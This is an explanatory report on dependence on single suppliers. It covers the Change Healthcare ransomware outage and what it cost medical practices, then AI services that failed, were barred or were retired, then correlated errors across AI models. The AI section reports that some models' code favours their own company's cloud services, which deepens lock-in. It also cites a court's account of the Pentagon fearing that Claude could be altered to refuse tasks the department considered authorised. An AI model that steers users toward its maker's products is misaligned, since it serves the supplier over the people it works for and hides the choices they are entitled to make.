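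Judge Nichols ruled for UnitedHealth in September 2022. To address the first argument, he ordered the company to sell ClaimsXten to the investment firm TPG, a $2.2 billion sale it had already arranged. He found the second argument speculative, because UnitedHealth had internal rules against sharing such data and would risk $63 billion of outside revenue by breaking them. The government also had no testimony from a rival insurer that it would innovate less. He rejected the third argument too. UnitedHealth completed the purchase in October, and the government filed a notice of appeal in November, which Applied Antitrust includes in its collection of merger documents.

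None of the three arguments concerned what would happen if Change stopped working. Under merger law, the question is whether a deal will reduce competition. Change was already the largest clearinghouse before UnitedHealth bought it, so blocking the sale would have left doctors just as dependent on it. But the government had a warning in one of its own court filings, which quoted Change as saying that the healthcare system "would not work without Change Healthcare".

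### From the break-in to the final count

On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter a Change portal for remote access. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that the portal didn't require multi-factor authentication, although UnitedHealth's policy did. UnitedHealth had owned Change for about 16 months by then, which seems long enough to find a portal that didn't follow the policy. PowerSchool also had an old portal without the multi-factor authentication its policy required.

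The intruders moved through Change's systems and copied data for nine days. On the morning of 21 February they ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. UnitedHealth didn't yet know how they had got in, so it cut Change's data centres off from everyone else. Witty told the Senate that this was extremely disruptive but right, and that there was no evidence of the infection spreading beyond Change. Disconnecting them was probably right, since a clearinghouse has links to a large part of the health system, but it meant every customer lost the service at once.

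Change hadn't isolated its backups from the rest of its network, and the attack reached them too. UnitedHealth therefore rebuilt much of the system from scratch and restored it in stages, starting with pharmacies. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. On 1 May, Witty said that medical claims across the country were flowing at near-normal levels and that Change's payment service was at about 86% of its earlier volume. At the end of August, Change was still restoring some services.

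UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG's Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the group that ran the ransomware kept the money and shut down without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner still had the data and took it to a second group. That group demanded another payment, which UnitedHealth didn't make.

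Change took almost 18 months to establish how many people's data the criminals had stolen. In its first report to the government, in July 2024, it gave a placeholder of 500. It later raised the number to 100 million, then 190 million, and finally, as of 31 July 2025, 192.7 million. Change may have counted some people twice because it couldn't match every variant spelling of a name.

### Two surveys of doctors

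The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed practices twice in the spring of 2024 and published both sets of results under the title *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024). Respondents could skip questions, but only the first set of results shows how many people answered each group of questions.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 March–3 April | 19–24 April |
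| Replies | About 1,400 | 593 |
| From practices with ten or fewer doctors | 1,097 | 424 |
| Claim payments | 36% suspended (of 940) | 85% still disrupted |
| Submitting claims | 32% unable (of 940) | 75% still facing barriers |
| Electronic remittance advice | 39% unable to get it (of 940) | 79% unable to get it |
| Couldn't make payroll | 31% (of 786) | 34% |
| Used personal funds for expenses | 55% (of 786) | 62% |
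| Cut office hours | 15% (of 786) | 15% |

Both surveys were informal, and doctors chose whether to answer. The association calls the first a "convenience sample" in its *Advocacy Update spotlight on Change Healthcare cyberattack survey results* (2024). A practice that couldn't pay its staff had more reason to reply than one that barely noticed the outage. Of those who answered the payroll question, 31% reported trouble, or about 244 respondents. If nobody who skipped the question had that trouble, the share falls to about 17% of everyone who took part.

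The surveys also don't show that payment problems more than doubled in April. Different people answered the second survey, which was about continuing problems, so practices that had recovered had little reason to respond. The question also changed, from whether payments had stopped to whether they had been disrupted in any way.

A week after the April results, Witty told the Senate that only a small number of providers still had serious trouble. His statement and the results could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because one per cent of the 189,000 providers that used Change would be nearly 1,900, more than three times the number that replied to the survey.

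### Evidence from hospitals and claims data

The American Hospital Association (2024) sent a survey to every American hospital and received about 1,000 replies between 9 and 12 March. Of the hospitals that replied, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% reported an effect on patient care. The survey was broader than the doctors' surveys, but most hospitals didn't reply, and the association was lobbying for relief at the time.

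Claims records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, cites data from the company Kodiak Solutions on 1,850 hospitals and 250,000 doctors. The claims they submitted between 21 February and 9 March fell short by $6.3 billion. Strata, another data company, found that hospitals' first-quarter revenue was 16.5% to 17.9% below projections, depending on hospital size.

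The strongest evidence comes from *Lessons From CMS Relief Funding After Cyberattack On Change Healthcare*, a study of nearly 4,400 hospitals by a University of Minnesota team led by Neprash. It compared hospitals' revenue from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, with the same weeks a year earlier. Among hospitals that received emergency Medicare funding, this revenue fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks, according to McDill (2025), in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*. These hospitals had applied for help, so the average hospital probably lost less.

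Their revenue then rose above 2023 levels in April and May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*. Much of the missing money was therefore only delayed. A large hospital typically holds four to ten months of cash and can wait for it. A practice with a few weeks of cash may not survive the delay, and the Office of Financial Research says a few providers closed or sold their businesses. One doctor told the American Medical Association that they had to sell to a hospital system. An outage at a dominant supplier can thus push its customers to consolidate too.

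Some of the money never came. In the second survey, 27% of respondents said insurers had denied claims for missing a filing deadline. There is much less evidence about the outage's effects on patients' health than about its financial effects. One doctor described a patient who went without a drug for two months because nobody could get the insurer's approval, and whose disease flared.

### Why practices couldn't just switch

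In the merger case, Judge Nichols had found that the vendors that submit claims for doctors usually connect to several clearinghouses and can redirect claims among them "with ease". A trial witness called the market "extremely competitive".

Many practices managed to switch clearinghouses. In the first survey, 48% of the 772 respondents had engaged another one. Witty said UnitedHealth pushed work to Change's competitors, and this helped claims recover nationally before Change did. The second survey asked practices that hadn't switched what had stopped them.

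| Obstacle | Share of those who hadn't switched |
|---|---|
| Time it would take | 54% |
| Incompatible insurer systems or exclusive contracts | 36% |
| Records or practice software didn't support the switch | 32% |
| Too expensive | 25% |

The results give that base only for the 54%, but the other figures appear to share it. They don't give the number of practices in the group, and respondents could evidently name more than one obstacle. The percentages therefore don't describe all doctors, and they leave out the problems of those who did switch. One practice had 9,000 claims denied after it switched.

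Time ranked first among the obstacles to setting up a new clearinghouse, presumably because the staff who would have done it were already chasing unpaid claims by phone and on paper. Software was another obstacle, and a practice couldn't fix it alone. One respondent was waiting for a records company to rewrite its program and complained that "they are not in a hurry".

One respondent put the cost of setting up a back-up clearinghouse at about $10,000. That respondent's organisation also expected to pay an extra 2% on all claims, or about $1 million, because one of its insurers had changed clearinghouses. Small practices complained that Change Healthcare's rivals were charging three times as much. Practices that needed a replacement within days couldn't shop around, so they had little chance to benefit from the hard competition for new customers that Klemperer's theory describes.

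Exclusive contracts made the outage harder to avoid. Change had exclusivity clauses with more than a third of its clients, according to the Office of Financial Research. Some insurers used Change as their only gateway, so when it went offline they had no automated way to process claims. Even doctors who had always used a competitor couldn't get claims through to those insurers.

Change did waive the clauses, possibly under pressure from insurance regulators. That allowed other clearinghouses to connect, but somebody still had to build and test each connection. The judge's finding that claims could easily be redirected was therefore right for claims that already had a second route, but not where an insurer could be reached through only one clearinghouse.

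### Loans, paper and personal savings

On 9 March, 17 days after the shutdown, the agency that runs Medicare announced advance payments. A provider could get up to 30 days of its average Medicare income, interest-free, and the agency took the money back from the provider's claims over the next 90 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' Change Healthcare hack relief funds overpaid most receiving hospitals*. In all, 8,538 providers received $3.3 billion. The 476 hospitals among them got about $2.2 billion, an average of $4.6 million each, while the other providers averaged roughly $136,000.

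The formula was quick to apply but inaccurate. A hospital that lost 66% of its Medicare revenue for six weeks lost about 28 days' worth, so a full 30-day advance slightly overpaid it. A hospital that lost all of its Medicare revenue for six weeks was left 12 days' revenue short. Neprash's team found a median overpayment of $314,302, but about a third of the hospitals that got funding received less than they had lost.

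Hospitals also had to apply, and many didn't. At least 312 hospitals that received nothing had larger disruptions than the median recipient, and they were more often rural or independent. Some may have borrowed from UnitedHealth instead, though the researchers couldn't observe this. They recommend contacting small and rural hospitals directly next time and using current claims data to find the ones in trouble.

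UnitedHealth lent more than Medicare did. It had advanced over $6.5 billion by 26 April 2024, including early payment of some claims, and eventually lent about $9 billion without interest. With the clearinghouse down, the company couldn't see the claims it needed to work out how much help some practices required, and Witty admitted that its early offers to them were too small as a result.

The loans put practices in an uncomfortable position because the lender also owned the failed clearinghouse and an insurer that owed them money. Witty had said practices would not have to repay until they judged themselves financially stable. By April 2025, practices were reporting that they had received letters demanding full repayment and threatening to withhold payment for claims, according to The HIPAA Journal. Optum, which ran the loan programme, said it was working with practices on flexible plans.

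Emergency funding reached only some of the doctors who needed it. Among the 443 who answered that part of the first survey, nearly 25% had received help from UnitedHealth or Optum and 12% from Medicare, while 55% had used their own money. By the second survey, 29% of respondents were relying on bank loans, including one at 14% interest.

Paper claims also allowed some payments to continue. They cost insurers far more to handle than electronic claims, by some estimates over ten times as much. Doctors complained that insurers took weeks to process them and then rejected them for small errors, and some insurers refused paper altogether. The oncology practice wrote its own workarounds for scheduling and, as Targeted Oncology's *Physician Practices Bear the Cost of the Change Healthcare Ransomware Attack* recounts, took about six weeks to get close to normal.

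### What changed afterwards

Change waived the exclusivity terms in its contracts during the crisis, but that waiver doesn't prevent Change or other companies from signing new exclusive contracts. The main advice to doctors has been to arrange their own backup. The American Academy of Family Physicians' guide *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) suggests arranging a second clearinghouse, staying able to send paper claims, reviewing the security terms in contracts and testing a downtime plan every year. The $10,000 set-up cost looks small beside the $50,000 in extra payroll that one respondent attributed to the outage, though a doctor working alone might reasonably decline to pay it. A second clearinghouse also doesn't help when an insurer accepts claims through only one gateway.

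The legal response has focused on security. The federal health department opened an investigation into whether Change and UnitedHealth had followed the health-privacy law HIPAA, and it proposed a rule that would require multi-factor authentication at organisations the law covers. Witty told the Senate that UnitedHealth supported minimum security standards. An authentication requirement might well have prevented this attack, but it wouldn't have given any practice another way to submit claims.

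Several lawsuits are also under way. A Nebraska court has allowed the state's case against Change, Optum and UnitedHealth to proceed, and a federal court in Minnesota is handling claims from patients and medical providers together. In August 2026, two shareholder groups accused UnitedHealth of ignoring security lapses (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*).

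UnitedHealth could absorb the cost of the outage more easily than its customers could. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) puts the cost of UnitedHealth's response at $2.4 billion, but the rating agency S&P didn't expect the attack to affect the company's credit rating materially. A supplier in that position has less incentive to prevent an outage than the damage to its customers justifies, unless courts or regulators make it pay for more of that damage.

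### How far the case applies to AI workspaces

Schools would have much the same trouble switching suppliers as doctors did. A school whose AI workspace went down for a month would also find plenty of rival products. But it would need a privacy agreement, new accounts and working connectors before teachers could use pupils' data in one of them. Staff would have to arrange these while covering for the missing system. A district that wants a backup supplier for emergencies has to approve and test it beforehand.

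Small organisations would probably suffer most again. A large district has technical staff who can set up a replacement, while a small one might have a single person doing that job part-time. The financial danger is lower in schools, because a public school still receives funding when its lesson-planning software fails. A private tutor who bills families through the workspace faces more financial risk.

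Emergency funding would help much less. Medicare and UnitedHealth could lend against claims that insurers would eventually pay, so the loans covered a delay. Money might pay for substitute staff or another subscription, but it can't bring back a missed lesson.

The biggest difference is that payment, unlike drafting, requires a network. A doctor can't get paid unless the insurer accepts the claim, and the insurer chooses its own gateway. A teacher can write Monday's lesson on paper or with a rival chatbot without any other organisation having to connect to it. The 36% of practices held back by insurers' systems or exclusive contracts have no real counterpart in lesson planning. They would have one if an exam board accepted marked coursework only through one company's workspace, because every school using that board would then depend on that company, even if it used another supplier for everything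 else.

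## AI suppliers that failed, went offline or were barred

Change Healthcare's customers eventually got their clearinghouse back, but Los Angeles schools lost an AI assistant they had launched in March 2024. The district switched it off three months later, when the company that built it ran short of money. Technical faults, government orders and suppliers' decisions to retire a model have also cut users off from AI services. A second supplier would have helped with some of these losses but not others, partly because products with different names often run on the same model or cloud.

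### The company behind "Ed"

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Its main product sent personalised text messages to families to reduce absences, according to Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*. In 2023 the company beat two other bidders for the much harder job of building Ed, a chatbot that would draw on many of the Los Angeles district's databases and answer questions such as what grade a child had in maths. Smith-Griffin wanted Ed to bring all of a pupil's digital tools into one place. That makes it an early attempt at a single AI platform, though it was for pupils and parents, not teachers.

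*FBI Raid of L.A. Supe Carvalho's Home, Office* (Peele, Márquez Rosales and Festerwald, 2026) puts the Los Angeles school district's contract with AllHere at $6.2 million. The contract began in July 2023 and ran for two years, with three optional one-year renewals. The district paid about $3 million before the project stopped. Officials deny that the district lost money, saying AllHere delivered specific products and services for that sum, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*.

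The district planned to start with its 100 lowest-performing schools, but only a few schools tried Ed, each with a sample of pupils and parents. On 14 June 2024, AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its employees. Smith-Griffin left the company, and the district shut down the chatbot. AllHere's staff had been checking some of Ed's answers, and nobody was left to do it. By September the company was in bankruptcy. *Feds zero in on maker of LAUSD's failed AI chatbot* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that a court-appointed trustee was liquidating its assets to pay creditors.

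Families lost little when the chatbot Ed closed, because few had come to depend on it. Young (2024) reports in *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* that some of the information in the system stayed available without the chatbot. Ed had drawn grades and attendance from the district's own databases, which the closure did not affect.

The district kept the rights to the chatbot under the contract, and a spokesperson insisted that Ed "belongs to Los Angeles Unified". Those rights didn't keep the chatbot running after the district lost the people who operated it. In November 2024 the district still hoped to salvage the unplugged chatbot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). Michael Feldstein, an education technology consultant, told Young that, at a guess, linking nearly every important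 learning system in a district could cost ten times what Los Angeles was paying. Another supplier would have had to redo much of that work, so a back-up company would have helped only if it had already built the links.

The contract also made pupils' data the district's exclusive property and required AllHere to delete a pupil's information on request. Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the company was still taking the technical steps needed to prevent a breach or deliberate misuse by an employee. The question was a good one because AllHere had just furloughed most of its staff, leaving fewer people to protect the data or carry out deletion requests. There seems to be no public confirmation of what AllHere deleted.

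### Who else Ed relied on

Chris Whiteley, a senior engineer whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, warned district and state officials about how Ed handled data. By his account, it put pupils' personal details into every prompt, even when the question didn't require them, and sent seven of eight requests to servers abroad. The district replied that it had reviewed Ed closely for compliance with privacy law and its own policies.

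The source code Whiteley gave reporters also showed that Ed passed prompts to a Microsoft AI service that connects to ChatGPT. Parents saw an animated sun with the district's branding, but they were relying on AllHere, Microsoft and probably OpenAI's models. The Microsoft service continued after AllHere collapsed. A contract with a second model supplier would not have helped Los Angeles, because it had lost the company that connected the model to the schools.

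This layering makes it harder for a buyer to rescue a failed AI company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that a bankrupt company whose product calls somebody else's model has only a limited licence to use that model. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) adds that such a product may also depend on outside data, infrastructure and service commitments. The district said several businesses were interested in acquiring AllHere, but any buyer would probably have needed new agreements with Microsoft and others to run Ed.

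AllHere's failure also affected a second large school district. The company had collected about $1.6 million from Miami-Dade's schools under a 2022 contract, the Miami Herald reports, and later defaulted on it.

### The fraud case

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she inflated AllHere's finances to get millions of dollars from investors (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). The case was still open in February 2026. Both sides had repeatedly asked to postpone hearings, and in September 2025 a prosecutor asked for time to discuss "a potential disposition", which may mean a plea agreement.

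The FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, in February 2026. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the search related to the AllHere contract. Prosecutors had not charged Carvalho when he resigned in June, and he has denied wrongdoing through his lawyers.

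A Los Angeles official defended the choice of AllHere by citing its favourable press. *Time* had named it one of the world's top education technology companies in April 2024, two months before the furloughs. Asking for the company's accounts would have been a better check, but if the allegations are true, the accounts might also have misled the district.

OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger than AllHere, so sudden bankruptcy is a more realistic worry with the small specialist companies whose products plug into their workspaces. Nelson advised investing $10,000 in five teacher-led projects before making one multimillion-dollar bet. If one small project fails, the others can continue, provided they don't all use the same model.

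### Outages at OpenAI and Cloudflare

On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update caused many of the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models to lose their network connection. OpenAI said this left it short of capacity. For more than ten hours, many requests were slow or failed, including requests to ChatGPT, to its video generator Sora, and to the API that other companies' products use to reach its models.

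That incident alone lasted longer than the 7.2 hours a year that a platform with 0.5% downtime would lose, though some requests still got through and part of it fell outside working hours. A teacher with a Claude or Gemini account could have kept working. But a teacher who switched from ChatGPT to a lesson-planning site might have found that it was failing too, if the site used OpenAI's models under its own brand.

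An outage on 18 November 2025 shows why a profession that uses two AI companies could still lose access to both. It started at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection software reads. The file exceeded the software's limit, so the software failed and visitors to many sites got error pages.

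A Cloudflare outage made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people, although there was nothing wrong with either company's models. Cloudflare says the outage began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all Cloudflare's systems were working by 17:06. On the American east coast, the worst of it ran from 6:20 to 9:30 a.m., when teachers are getting ready for the first lessons. A district that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, and would have needed worksheets it had already printed or a service that didn't use Cloudflare.

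Neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare measured how much work people lost or how many switched to a rival, so the incidents show which services fail together but not how heavily people depended on them. For most teachers in 2025, three hours without a chatbot was probably only an inconvenience.

Customers find it hard to discover these shared suppliers in advance. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI supply chains often grow with little documentation of what each product depends on. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of how concentration in AI affects rights in the EU, points out that several competing models may rely on one cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. A district comparing two lesson planners therefore has to find out which model each one uses, which cloud runs it and which network company carries the traffic. The answers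 can also go out of date, because a supplier can change the model, cloud or network company without renaming the product.

### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic's models were working normally when the US government moved to stop its agencies and contractors from using them. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic allowed many national-security uses of its models but prohibited two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

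| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February–3 March | President Trump and Hegseth label Anthropic a supply chain risk, order all federal agencies to stop using its products and ban defence contractors from doing any business with it |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
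| Late March | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocks the wider ban |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause a separate Pentagon designation |
| August | Lin rules the designation in her case unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the Pentagon's separate designation by 2–1 |

The two courts ruled differently because they were considering different legal powers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) concerns the orders of 27 February and 3 March, which banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. Lin called the government's record justifying those orders "slim". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found the Pentagon had illegally punished the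 company for criticising its views on AI.

The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk in the department's systems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Contractors can apparently still use Claude for other customers if they keep it out of their Pentagon work. The ruling doesn't protect the wider ban, which Lin ruled against, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic is considering challenging the Washington decision further.

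The department's concern covered Claude in its information systems, whether its own staff or a contractor had put it there. A contractor therefore has to cancel its subscriptions and also check the products it buys from other companies, any of which may use Claude without displaying the name. It also has to replace anything it has built around the model, such as saved instructions, database connections and tests of the output. Public accounts of the case don't show how long this took or what it cost.

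A second supplier would have helped more here than in any of the other cases, because rival models were working and the order didn't apply to them. But the Pentagon had no substitute ready for its most sensitive work. Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Lin accepted that the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels but invoked a rarely used law instead. An ordinary wind-down would have ended the Pentagon's own use without designating Anthropic a security risk. Contractors might then have kept tools unrelated to the disagreement over weapons and surveillance.

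Although these orders weren't aimed at schools, a state could bar a supplier from its classrooms. Its districts would then have to find every product that used the banned model, as the contractors had to. If the state allowed 180 days, as the Pentagon did, the start date would matter a great deal. The Pentagon's period ran from 6 March to 2 September, which would give a school the whole summer to switch, but one starting in September would end in the middle of the school year.

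Katsas also wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Whether or not that fear was justified, any customer that uses a model on its supplier's servers depends on the supplier not to change it, and suppliers regularly change their models for ordinary commercial reasons.

### When a supplier retires a model

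On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without advance notice, replaced GPT-4o, which had long been the standard model in ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. In late January 2026 it announced a new retirement date, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 13 February. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

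Companies that build products on a model usually get more time. Anthropic, for example, promises them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Their software names a particular version of the model, and requests to that version fail after the retirement date. A careful developer tests the new version before switching. Teachers who use the product may not be told about the switch, and may notice only that the worksheets have become longer or the marking stricter.

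Retiring a model can make saved instructions wrong even when the new model is better. Suppose a teacher marks essays out of ten and finds that her assistant gives about one mark too many. She adds a line telling it to be stricter, and its marks now match hers. A year later the supplier replaces the model with one that would have matched her marks without the correction. Because her instruction is still there, an essay that deserves a seven now gets a six. The assistant doesn't report an error, and pupils who hand in work after the change get lower marks for work of the same quality than those who handed it in before.

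Checks can fail in the same way. A school might send an essay to a human marker whenever the assistant describes its confidence as "low". If the new model rarely uses that word, fewer essays reach a person, even if the model makes as many mistakes as the old one. Hopkins and colleagues warn that applications built around one model's quirks can be costly to "transplant" to another supplier. A new model from the same supplier can require some of the same work, although the accounts, files and permissions stay in place.

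A second supplier gives little protection when a supplier retires a model, because the replacement behaves differently and needs its own instructions. Using several products built on the retired model gives little protection either, because their makers all have to replace it by the same date. A school can keep using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, for as long as it likes, but somebody has to maintain the servers.

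Teachers can protect themselves with less effort by keeping about 20 essays they have marked by hand, with the pupils' names removed. When the model changes, they can run the essays through it again and compare the marks. If most marks have dropped by one, the teacher in the example would know to delete her line about strictness before the next class's essays came in.

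## Shared errors and lost skill in work done with AI

A teacher can use twenty essays she has marked by hand to detect a change in her AI assistant's marking, but not a mistake about a topic that none of the essays covers. A colleague who uses the same model may not notice the mistake either. Even when the platform is working normally, such mistakes happen, and people who leave a task to AI gradually get worse at doing it themselves.

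### The same 2%, scattered or shared

The harm from shared errors depends on more than how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 1,000 teachers each mark the same 50 exam answers and get 2% of them wrong, making 1,000 errors in 50,000 judgements. If they err independently, about 20 teachers are wrong about any one answer. A second teacher who checks the marking repeats only 2% of the first teacher's errors, so about 20 of the 1,000 errors go unnoticed and the rest show up as disagreements.

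Now suppose all 1,000 teachers use one AI model, and it marks one of the 50 answers wrongly. The error rate and the total are still 2% and 1,000, but every teacher is wrong about the same answer. Colleagues who check each other's work with the same model agree every time, so all 1,000 errors get through. Pupils who gave that answer lose the mark in every school. The one advantage is that once somebody spots the mistake, a single correction fixes all the errors.

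Different models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the overlap. If two markers each have an error rate of p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if they err independently, 1 if they make identical errors), the chance that both are wrong about an answer is p² + ρp(1 − p). The second marker therefore repeats a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the first marker's errors. With p at 2%, that share is 2% when ρ is 0 and 51% when ρ is 0.5. A school that pays a second supplier to check the first will catch more of the first's errors if ρ is low.

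### Whether different models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated job applicants.

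Models from the same company agreed only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often on the multiple-choice questions than models from different companies, so a buyer who uses models from several companies would still see most of the overlap. More accurate models also had more similar errors.

Newer models show the same pattern as the ones in that study. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses, a task fairly close to marking. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the error correlation between models from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as between the Gemini models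 (0.40).

Putting these correlations into the marking example gives a rough idea of what a second opinion is worth:

| Second opinion comes from | Correlation | Errors missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An independent marker | 0 | 20 |
| A small open-weight model checking a leading one | 0.07 | 89 |
| A leading model from another company | 0.42 | 432 |
| One of GPT, Claude and Grok checking another | 0.56 | 569 |
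| The same model, repeating its errors | 1 | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that every marker has an error rate of 2%, but in the test the small models were right only 66% of the time. A small model would therefore disagree with a leading one in about a third of cases, and a teacher would have to settle each disagreement.

Accuracy also matters more than one would guess from the correlations. By the same formula, two of GPT, Claude and Grok would both be wrong on about 5% of the test pairs, while two small models would both be wrong on about 16%, even though the small models' errors are less alike. Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using readings of the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim (9.8% within families and 8.9%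 across them). A school choosing a second model should therefore look first for one that makes few mistakes.

People also share errors, though apparently fewer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

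The correlation between two suppliers' models is hard to reduce to a single figure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the same two companies' models across 62 other tasks, where several rival models had correlations of around 0.90 with one another. The studies used different model versions and tasks, so a district that wants Gemini to check Claude's marking would have to test both on its own pupils' essays.

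Adding more models also has limited value. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can help with a question they all get wrong. In Chen's test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). The answer key may be wrong for some of these problems, so the true figure may be lower.

Using several models can still be far better than using one. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When every employer used the same model, the same quarter got all the interviews and the other 75% got none. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got none. Random rankings would have shut out only 0.3%, but that isn't the right target because some applicants were unsuitable.

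### Code that favours the model's own company

AI can also affect which other products a customer comes to depend on. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 programming tasks for *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*. Each task needed an outside service, such as file storage, translation or user login, that several companies offered. They tested ten models linked to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three models with no such link, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

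For each linked model, the researchers measured how often its code used the linked company's services. They then subtracted how often the three independent models chose those services, because any model will often pick a popular service. Six of the ten linked models favoured their own company's services by a statistically significant margin when answering a single request. The effect was usually larger when a model worked as an agent to build a ten-file program.

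| Model | Single request | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below zero | +16.3 points |

Early choices tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it chose Google's services 90.3% of the time in later files that did unrelated jobs. A human programmer might also stay with one company to avoid opening a second account, and the independent models persisted to some degree. But four of the five linked models that the researchers could compare persisted 30 to 47 points more than the independent ones.

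The results don't show why this happens. A company may, for instance, have trained its model on more of its own documentation without meaning to promote anything. The competing services also differ in quality and popularity. All the tasks were in Python, the researchers didn't include Claude among the 13, and Google has since replaced the Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers didn't measure whether the choices left anybody worse off.

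Still, such a preference could deepen lock-in. Suppose a school district technician asks an agent to build a program that texts parents when a child is absent. The agent uses its own company's login, storage and translation services. The program works, so the technician accepts it and copies parts of it into the next one. Three years later the district has a dozen such programs and would have to rewrite parts of all of them to leave that company. This could happen without anyone in the district comparing the alternatives or anyone at the supplier planning it.

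Technicians can reduce the risk by naming the service they want at the start. When the researchers specified the provider for the first file, the later files largely used the same one. Listing the alternatives in the request didn't reliably reduce the preference. No one seems to have similarly tested whether teachers' workspaces steer them towards the supplier's own quiz or document tools.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

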